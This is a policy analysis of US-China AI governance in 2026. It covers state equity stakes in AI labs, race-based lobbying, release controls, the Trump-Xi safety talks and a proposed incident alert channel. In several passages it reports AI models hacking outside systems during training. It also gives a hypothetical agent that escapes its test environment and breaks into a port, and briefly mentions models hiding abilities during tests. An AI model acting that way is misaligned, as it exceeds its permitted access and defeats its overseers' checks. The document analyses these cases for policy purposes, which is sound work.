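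| Illustrative figures, $ billion | No stake | 10% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage avoided | +4 | +4 |
| Cost to customers of waiting | −3 | −3 |
| Fall in the value of the government's shares | 0 | −2 |
| Net benefit of a delay | +1 | −1 |
| Decision | Delay and test | Release now |

For a government with no stake, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of catching the flaw is above 3%. A 10% stake raises that threshold to 5%. The stake matters only in close cases, where officials can also most easily talk themselves into a lower estimate of the risk.

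If the government owned 10% of every lab, delaying one would lower the value of its shares in that lab but raise the value of its shares in the rivals, so it would have no financial reason to favour one lab. But a safety rule that held back all the labs would cost it money. Sam Altman's proposal that every leading lab give the government 5% would therefore reduce the risk of favouritism while giving Washington a larger financial interest in the industry's growth. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

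Governments already have some of this interest through taxes on company profits. Shares are more tempting in one respect, because a president can quote their price. Trump told the same interviewers that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.

Intel is also the best American evidence of a government using its other powers to help a company it partly owns. In August 2025, the month of the government's deal with Intel, Apple was seeking relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. Trump and his commerce secretary used meetings about the tariff to urge Apple to have Intel make some of its chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* (Goswami, 2026) reported that Intel's shares rose 9% when Trump announced an Apple-Intel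 deal in a post the following June, bringing the federal stake to about $67 billion. The government's gain on paper was roughly $5.5 billion. The government wants advanced chips made at home and would probably have tried to help Intel anyway, so the episode does not show that owning shares changed its behaviour.

Studies of pollution offer a more systematic test. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public facilities broke American clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. According to an LSE summary, regulators were 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for breaking the clean-air law, though only 1% less likely to impose any punitive sanction. But *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a study of wastewater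 by Earnhart and Jacobson, found that government-owned facilities mostly responded more strongly to regulators than private ones did.

These studies cover facilities that governments own outright, and a small stake should have a weaker effect. A government that fines its wholly owned company $1 billion gains nothing because it is paying itself, but a government with a 10% stake would gain $900 million overall. A minority stake also leaves managers answering mainly to private investors.

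In China the conflict of interest does not depend on shareholdings. Angela Zhang argues, in the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, that the government lacks a strong commitment to regulating AI because it is the industry's policymaker, investor, supplier and customer as well as its regulator. The 2023 rules on generative AI fit this account. The CAC's first draft required companies to ensure that generated content was true and to retrain a model within three months if it produced illegal content. Six other government bodies, including the planning and industry ministries, joined the CAC in issuing the final version, which dropped the deadline and required only appropriate measures. Regulators kept the political content rules, however, so a government with mixed motives can still be strict about the risks that threaten it most.

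### What ownership could add to oversight

Ownership could also improve oversight. A director appointed by the government would see test results and release plans earlier than an outside official. A shareholder with votes could back managers who wanted to delay a product. Funding can give a government influence even if it has few votes. Cheng and Lim found that Chinese local governments use financial support to get AI companies to follow the central government's aims. But those aims have mostly been to increase the use of AI, and a government could use the same influence to make a company move faster.

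The US government gave up most of these advantages in the Intel deal. Neither government needs shares to get information, because officials in both countries already see the most advanced models before release.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes separating the government's roles as shareholder and regulator. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the companies would get no exemption from safety, liability or competition law and no promise of a rescue. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but a fund with no votes and no contact with regulators would give the government no information or control. A government has to choose between a passive investment, which gives the public a share of the profits, and an active one, which could help it supervise the company but exposes the regulator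 to the conflict.

Even a passive fund could create political pressure if it paid households. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby estimated that 5% of the twelve largest American AI companies would be worth a little under $20,000 for each citizen under 18. If a new safety rule lowered those companies' value by a tenth, each child's account would lose almost $2,000, giving parents a reason to oppose the rule.

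The case for public ownership is stronger elsewhere in the supply chain. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks federal stakes for the Council, looks for strategic importance and a shortage of private capital, and OpenAI has raised plenty. MP Materials, which runs the only American rare-earth mine, is a better example. According to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, the federal government has taken a 15% stake in it to reduce dependence on China. That stake also gives officials no reason to release an AI model early.

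### Winning favours by pointing at the rival

If a government treats AI as a contest with another country, companies can present almost any request as help in winning it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, wrote in 2025 that American companies and their allies had first used the race with China to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and a 2022 package of antitrust bills. In what the institute calls the "AI arms race 2.0", the same argument also supports subsidies, direct investment and export controls, and helps make leading companies look too strategically important to fail.

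Transformer gives examples of the sales pitch. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a way of selling the company. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's proposed safety-testing law would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

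The effect of these appeals is harder to show. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, but he also worried about companies leaving the state. Companies have cited the rivalry with China on both sides of some disputes. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia used it to argue for looser ones. In June 2026, the US government held back models from two leading US labs, even though this might help their Chinese competitors.

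Some of the fears are well founded. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) rejects the idea that a country must win the race whatever the consequences, but it accepts that an American lead is worth having and that a serious contest would probably involve espionage. It cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but the scale would concern any developer.

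The threat of copying is real, but it does not justify every measure that companies request in its name. Stricter account checks and better computer security would make copying harder, but cancelling a safety test would not. Money for faster development may not secure a lasting lead either, because knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson infer that faster American development also speeds up China's.

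The rivalry has a similar effect in Beijing. A Chinese legal scholar wrote in 2023 that failure to develop AI was the greatest threat to national security. Zhang argues that American chip controls have added to the pressure on Chinese companies and made their government even less willing to regulate strictly. Each country's restrictions give companies in the other a better argument for government support.

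### Who can check the state and its favoured companies?

In each country, the government and a few leading companies would come to depend on each other. A president or party leader would want growth and military technology from the companies, which would want electricity, contracts and permission to release models. Either side could punish the other for refusing, so both would have reasons to settle matters privately. Smaller firms, workers and the public would have less say. Data & Society calls the emerging American version a "Big AI State", in which federal power sustains investments that technology companies, the fossil-fuel industry, property owners and asset managers all rely on.

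The way Washington uses its power adds to the danger. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June 2026 order continues Trump's habit of governing by broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rules. Discretion makes it easier to reward friends. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models was partly retaliation against the company for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude. Nobody has proved this motive, but secret rules make such suspicions hard to dismiss.

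The American alliance is not very stable. Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late September, and said in an interview the next day that Amodei's views on safety differed from the media's portrayal. In the same interview, he threatened AI companies with penalties after reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites. The companies also compete and often want different policies. Their disagreements make it less likely that one closed group will run American AI, but also give each company a reason to seek the president's favour.

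In the US, checks on the president come mostly from outside the executive branch. Congress could set terms for government equity stakes, and a House bill would create a legal framework for them. A lawsuit against Intel includes the claim that the government needs permission from Congress to own part of a listed company. States can pass their own AI laws, and voters can replace the president. These checks are slow, and a new president might keep the powers and use them to help different companies.

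In China the Party can discipline companies far more easily, but outsiders have little power over the Party. Its crackdown on technology companies from 2020 cost them more than $1 trillion in market value. In an interview for The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang judged that the crackdown had nevertheless strengthened the dominant companies and discouraged investment. The government then softened its approach to revive a weak economy. Investors can therefore restrain Beijing somewhat by withdrawing their money, and ministries and cities with different interests can resist one another. Ordinary citizens have no comparable way to object to a harmful system. Zhang warns that the full effects of AI could reach the top leaders too late to repair the damage.

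### The power to slow AI down

Governments offer subsidies and cheap land to speed up AI, but they can usually withhold what they can grant. The three main policy tools take effect at different speeds.

Blocking a release is the quickest form of control, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. But the developer can still use the model internally, even to help build its successor, and people can keep using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

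**Chips** affect development itself, since a lab without enough of them cannot train a larger model. Washington has the stronger position because American companies design the best chips and its officials already license exports, but it would need different legal powers to ration chips among American labs. Beijing can hold back imported chips at the border, but Transformer notes that it has made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's computing power, which belongs to many companies and cities.

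Electricity is the slowest means of control, because it mostly gives a government influence over data centres that developers have yet to build. China has the advantage here because the state owns the grid. American officials can refuse federal land or loans, but a developer may still find a private site and a utility willing to supply it.

Under a state-market model, a government that became seriously afraid of a new AI capability would have some tools it could use within days and others it could use for a longer slowdown. A free-market government could pass a law to do the same, but it would lose time setting up an agency and hiring experts. Both countries have already accepted somewhat slower AI development for other reasons, China to keep political control and help its chipmakers, and the United States to protect cybersecurity.

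None of this shows that either government would slow AI for long. The American controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and a longer delay would reduce investment further and let the rival country gain more ground. The tools governments would use are also crude. The Brennan Center (2026), an American legal institute, described the action against foreign users of Fable 5 as "chaotic" and a possible preview of future regulation. If a government used its powers badly or for favouritism, companies and courts might resist when it later had a good reason to use them.

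### What other countries would face

Most countries buy AI from companies in the United States or China. If both governments tie AI sales to foreign policy, buyers have to consider their relations with the seller's government as well as price and quality. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology instead of China's. A country that buys American AI helps the US government reach that goal, but also becomes easier for that government to pressure.

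A bank in Jakarta that used Fable 5 to detect fraud, for example, would have lost the model overnight in June 2026, and its government would have had no say in the decision. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats such decisions as a problem of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to rely on AI that another government cannot take away.

The bank could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, where neither government could switch it off, but the model would have been developed under Chinese political content rules. The bank's data centre might also need an American licence for the best chips. Many buyers will probably combine American chips with models from both countries, which protects them against losing one supplier but exposes them to both countries' restrictions.

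Some governments are trying to build their own AI industries. India pays for computing to support domestic developers and, Kalash reports, may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion initiative for large AI data centres, less than a tenth of what four American companies invested in 2025. Gulf states are using their sovereign wealth funds. The state-market model could spread this way without Washington or Beijing promoting it. But a country is not fully independent if its AI models run on imported processors. AI Now points out that Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" and sells the chips that such projects need.

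Competition between the two suppliers also benefits their customers. Chinese open-weight models have put pressure on American prices, and both governments offer help to win customers. Indonesia and Brazil have joined China's AI organisation without giving up American technology. Large countries like these can bargain, but a small country with few data centres has less to offer either side and may have to accept whichever package comes with a loan.

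Smaller countries may also be less safe. The June order gives chosen partners a head start in repairing their systems. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, GPT-5.6 at first went to only a small group of American companies. If that became normal, a hospital in Kenya would be waiting for access while American hospitals repaired their systems, and attackers using similar abilities could target it before it started its own repairs.

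## What have US-China talks on AI safety produced?

By early December 2026, talks between the US and China had produced a shared statement about nuclear weapons, an agreement to hold a regular AI dialogue, and a plan for a channel through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI accident. The talks had not limited what any AI company may build or release. American officials also report an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but China's published accounts do not mention it.

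### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The delegations announced no agreement and set no date for another meeting.

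Biden and Xi agreed on more when they met in Lima that November, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The statement includes no way to verify compliance, and both sides probably gave up little by making it, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But both governments published it in nearly the same words, which they have not done for any later limit on the use of AI.

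The talks then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

ChinaFile suggests that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led Washington to open talks with China. The timing fits, since the alarm began in April 2026 and Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in mid-May. The agenda also fits, because Nikkei reported before the first session that the Americans wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents.

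Beijing was concerned partly because Anthropic does not sell in China, so Chinese banks and power companies could not use Mythos to find security holes in their own systems. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had also asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Xiao attributes the talks more generally to the pace of AI development and a growing number of incidents involving frontier models. Mythos probably made the talks more urgent, but it is hard to know whether they would have happened without it.

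Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, also records a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the fall. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that the leaders had discussed AI guardrails and sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The Next Web interpreted this as a sign of further talks more than a policy announcement.

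Officials took another four months to hold the first session. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said only that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to 新京报's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

### The first session, in New York

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September. Diplomats and national-security officials had handled AI in Geneva, but here it was one subject in a meeting of economic officials who were also negotiating tariffs and rare earths.

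Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national-security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. Loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests that week, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

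The Chinese side said much less. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, has only one sentence on AI and omits the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad". On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the session as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably counting from the May agreement and leaving out Geneva.

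### The Washington summit

On the morning of Xi's 24 September visit to the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and called for AI to be "always under human control".

Trump sounds more cooperative in the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026). In it, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Xi proposes to continue the dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and work together against misuse. Xi also says the countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about chip controls.

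Both governments published the results on 26 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement. The two militaries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

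The statements differ over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. This could become a practical problem when officials decide which systems the dialogue covers. For example, most people would count a deepfake generator or a faulty trading algorithm as AI, but few would call either super intelligence.

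The agreement covered less than AI companies were requesting. On 23 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing had agreed only to a two-country version of the alert system. One reason was a lack of time. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the two sides had left specific issues for November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

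### What Bessent expected from November

Bessent described the American plans on 10 November, at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dinner in New York. He said Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen, their latest, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to discuss keeping human judgment in command. But he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries.

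At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade, science and culture and for careful handling of disagreements, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The US expected an exchange on testing, but China's September statement had not listed testing as a subject either, so the exchange was not yet a shared plan.

The two countries would also bring very different tests to such an exchange, since China mostly tests chatbots' answers and the United States mostly tests cyber abilities. Officials could still compare methods, such as how they make sure a model is not hiding an ability during a test, without sharing the questions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*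 recommends that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly, and that the two sides consider restrictions on releases only after they have built some trust.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended for China, and Bessent travelled with Trump. China published an English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and a longer Chinese one, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), but neither confirms the main American claims about AI.

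| Subject | American account | Chinese readouts |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured them | No mention |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed to this | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent named human judgment as a subject for the dialogue | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |
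| Further cooperation on AI | Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks, and Trump listed super intelligence with farm goods and energy as areas for cooperation |

The guardrails claim comes from Trump's interview, not from an agreed text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that "we didn't get into the definition". On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), released that day, promoted a separate interview with Fox News. No American fact sheet like September's is known to have followed.

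The military claim is more specific, but Bessent described it in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Suppose a commander orders an attack by drones that choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the second version because a human started it, but it would break the first because no human approved the targets.

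Xi's call for human control fits Bessent's account, but Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington two months earlier, when nobody reported a military agreement. Governments also leave things out of their readouts, so China's silence does not mean it denies the agreement. Probably both leaders endorsed the general principle and the Americans described this as an agreement. The reported agreement covers far more military activity than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because only one government has described it.

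It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next dialogue as planned for November. By early December there was no public sign of a separate session. The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange, since Bessent had presented it that way beforehand. If so, the exchange produced no published progress on the incident channel. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

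Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, which could include AI. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. That meeting will probably focus on tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and on a trade truce that expires in January. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami.

### How the incident channel would work

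The governments have explained what the channel is for but have not published a procedure. Suppose an American lab is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into computers around the world, including those of a Chinese port. A warning might go through these steps:

1. The lab notices the problem and tells the US government.
2. An American official decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
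3. The official tells a Chinese counterpart which system is involved, what it is doing, how the lab is trying to stop it, and that the government did not order it.
4. The Chinese official confirms receipt and warns the port.
5. The two sides update each other until the incident is over.

Without the warning, engineers at the port would see an intrusion from American computers and might take it for an attack by the US government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who worries about this kind of mistake. He points to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent.

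Real incidents have already come close to this example. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, that summer.

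A warning depends on the lab telling its government quickly. California's 15-day deadline for reporting most safety incidents is too long, and the reports go to the state, not the federal government. The channel would work much better if both countries also required their companies to report serious incidents to the national government immediately.

### Which incidents would count?

The proposal Bessent made in New York would cover only incidents that amount to national-security events. The Australian breach would probably fall below that threshold, and it did not affect China. A high threshold spares both governments from disclosing embarrassing failures and makes each warning more likely to get attention. But officials might go years without using the channel and be slow to understand a warning when one came.

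In the Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天 argues that the two countries should first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. It also argues that governments need incident reports to learn how the risks develop, which favours a lower threshold for reporting. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, offers a possible compromise. Urgent warnings would cover a narrow range of technical incidents, and officials would keep the channel in use through regular non-emergency exchanges.

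The same proposal would limit the channel to dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and theft of a model by a third party. The governments would handle deliberate attacks by each other elsewhere, perhaps through the planned military crisis communications. But officials often cannot tell in the first hours whether an intrusion is deliberate, so they may have to use the channel before they know whether the incident belongs there.

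### Who would answer, and what would they do?

Neither government has said which office would staff the channel. The US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier negotiated it, but neither is an obvious choice to handle a software emergency. CAISI or the National Security Agency in the United States, and the CAC in China, might be better suited. The people on duty would need enough technical knowledge to understand a warning and enough authority to reach a minister at any hour.

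They would also need permission to answer. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary tried to call China's defense minister, who declined to talk. Regular contact might make a refusal less likely. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

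Nothing published so far obliges a government that receives a warning to do anything. It could send back technical information that helps the lab stop the agent, or protect its own systems and stay silent. If Washington explained which software flaw the agent was using, China's hackers could also use it against American companies that had not yet fixed it. A government that feared this would send vaguer warnings, which would be less useful to the port.

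The provisional recommendations would keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, much as Bessent described it in New York. 玉渊谭天 calls for stricter terms, with deadlines, a list of information to share and consequences for a government that fails to report. The commentary is not an official Chinese position, and neither government has published terms of this kind. Under a voluntary arrangement, Beijing could not tell whether a month without reports meant that American labs had had no serious incidents or that Washington had decided not to report them, and Washington would have the same problem with Chinese labs.

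## Does similarity make safety talks easier or harder?

If both countries kept a state-market model, their governments would find it easier to carry out an AI safety agreement and harder to believe each other while negotiating one. So far, fear of an accident and the state of trade relations seem to have mattered more to safety talks than similarity has.

Talks between rivals can require four things: a shared interest, governments able to make their companies comply, a way to check whether each side keeps its promises, and political permission at home. Modest talks need only some of them. Both governments said in September 2026 that their dialogue was meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Exchanging views requires little more than a shared interest and political permission. A limit on what companies may build or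 release would require all four.

### A shared interest

An AI model can do damage in both countries no matter where it was developed, so Washington and Beijing would have reason to prevent accidents under any economic system. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who says both want to avoid a catastrophe. But both have also said how much AI matters to them in global competition, and Kreps thinks this makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

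Chinese interest in the most extreme risks has grown since the 2024 Geneva talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for such risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) adds a political motive, since an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The center suspects that Beijing worries less about Chinese labs, which it thinks it can handle, than about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

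A state-market model slightly strengthens the shared interest in preventing accidents, because a government that has put public money into AI would lose more if an accident discredited the industry. But it also makes requests for safety measures look less sincere. If the US government owned 5% of OpenAI and asked Beijing to hold back a Chinese open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws, the request would protect American computers and the value of the government's shares. Chinese officials could not tell which mattered more to Washington.

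China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, raised a similar problem in a post shortly before the September talks. It asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", in the translation quoted by the Center for American Progress.

### Governments that can make companies comply

Release controls are the best reason to think similarity makes safety talks easier. In 2024, American negotiators could promise little about what private labs would release. By July 2026, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the launch of another at the government's request. The CAC could already delay the release of a Chinese chatbot. If the two governments agreed to keep any model that could design a new pathogen off the market until experts had checked its safeguards, each would have officials who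 could carry out the agreement. The Center for American Progress sees Washington's rapid change of policy as a possible opening for diplomacy because it shows the United States is willing to act.

Agencies with similar jobs could also have more useful talks. In Geneva, according to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. If CAISI met the officials who test models for the CAC, both delegations would at least be there to discuss testing. The governments have not yet done much of this, and economic officials led the 2026 talks on both sides.

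The CCTV post also demanded that Washington first prove its rules were equally effective against American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly done so. Washington's June framework covers American models but exempts Chinese open-weight ones. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. But the framework is unpublished, so Beijing cannot check what it requires of American labs.

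Release controls also don't cover some of the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. Neither country's release process covers models that companies use only internally, so neither government could currently promise much about what happens inside a lab.

Washington has also been slow to offer its new powers in negotiations. Before the September session, it suggested asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. Beijing may in any case discount an American promise that rests on executive power, since a court or the next president could end it.

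### Ways to check promises

Under a state-market model, each government learns more about its own labs but very little about the other country's. Satellites that can photograph a missile silo can't show whether a lab has tested a model for dangerous abilities or what the tests found. If both governments kept records of tests done before release, they could at least show them to each other, though each would have to take the other's records partly on faith.

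The National Security Agency runs the classified federal test, but it is a poor choice for sharing results with China because it also spies on foreign governments. Chinese officials would hesitate to tell it anything, and it would be unlikely to show them the test. CAISI would make a better counterpart because it is a civilian body.

Unofficial meetings could help too. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend that the American national laboratories help bring more scientists into these meetings. Both work at one of those laboratories, Sandia, which runs a Cooperative Monitoring Center.

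State shareholdings make checking harder. A government that owns part of a lab has a financial reason to keep the lab's failures quiet, on top of the usual reluctance to embarrass a national champion in front of a rival.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma occurs when a state tries to make itself safer and unintentionally makes another state less safe. In the classic case, a country buys weapons to defend itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence or attack, so it buys weapons too, and both end up worse off.

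Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, extends the idea to technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Here the uncertainty is about which use a country has in mind. Kot calls the ease of telling them apart "dual-use distinguishability". When it is low, a rival tends to plan for the worst. With AI, the spiral could run as follows:

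1. China funds a lab to develop software for factories.
2. American officials cannot tell whether the Chinese military will also use the lab's models, so they restrict chip sales.
3. Chinese officials see an attempt to hold back their economy. They spend more on domestic chips and tie AI companies more closely to the state.
4. The closer ties persuade American officials that they were right to worry, and they tighten the restrictions.

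Neither government needs to be aggressive for this to happen. People interpreted the American chip controls of October 2022 in very different ways from the start. US officials said the controls targeted China's military, while one analyst Kot quotes thought the aim was to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer".

Earlier research on the problem focused on the technology. Kot argues that the structure of a country's economy matters too, especially how much control the state has over companies and how closely civilian and military industry are connected. For example, the United States worries about Chinese chips but hardly about Taiwan's, even though Taiwan's are better.

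Kot tests this argument on the history of American export policy. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, Washington banned arms sales to China but went on selling technology for civilian use, so it had to work out which Chinese buyers were really civilian. Xi Jinping later strengthened the Party's control over business and promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. American officials became less confident that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. The 2022 controls covered sales of the most advanced chips to any customer in China, for any use.

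Kot's signs that a company is close to its government include state shareholders, official vetoes, subsidies, defence contracts and managers who used to work for the state. Leading American AI companies would show more of these signs now than in 2023. Several have defence contracts, an intelligence agency can examine their models before release, and the president has talked about taking shares in them. Chinese officials may increasingly see OpenAI the way American officials see Huawei. If the United States keeps moving towards a state-market model, Beijing will have the same grounds for suspecting American companies that Washington already has for suspecting Chinese ones.

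It is hard to say how much this would change Chinese behaviour. Kot studied only American perceptions of China and notes that Chinese strategists have probably long seen American civilian and military industry as closely integrated. In Marxist theory, political and economic power are also not truly separate. If Beijing already assumed in 2023 that American companies were closely tied to the state, a government stake in one of them would do little to change its view.

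Kot also considers the objection that hostility causes both the suspicion and the export controls. When China entered the Korean War, Washington banned all trade with it, without separating civilian goods from military ones. Kot acknowledges that a single country's history cannot settle this question.

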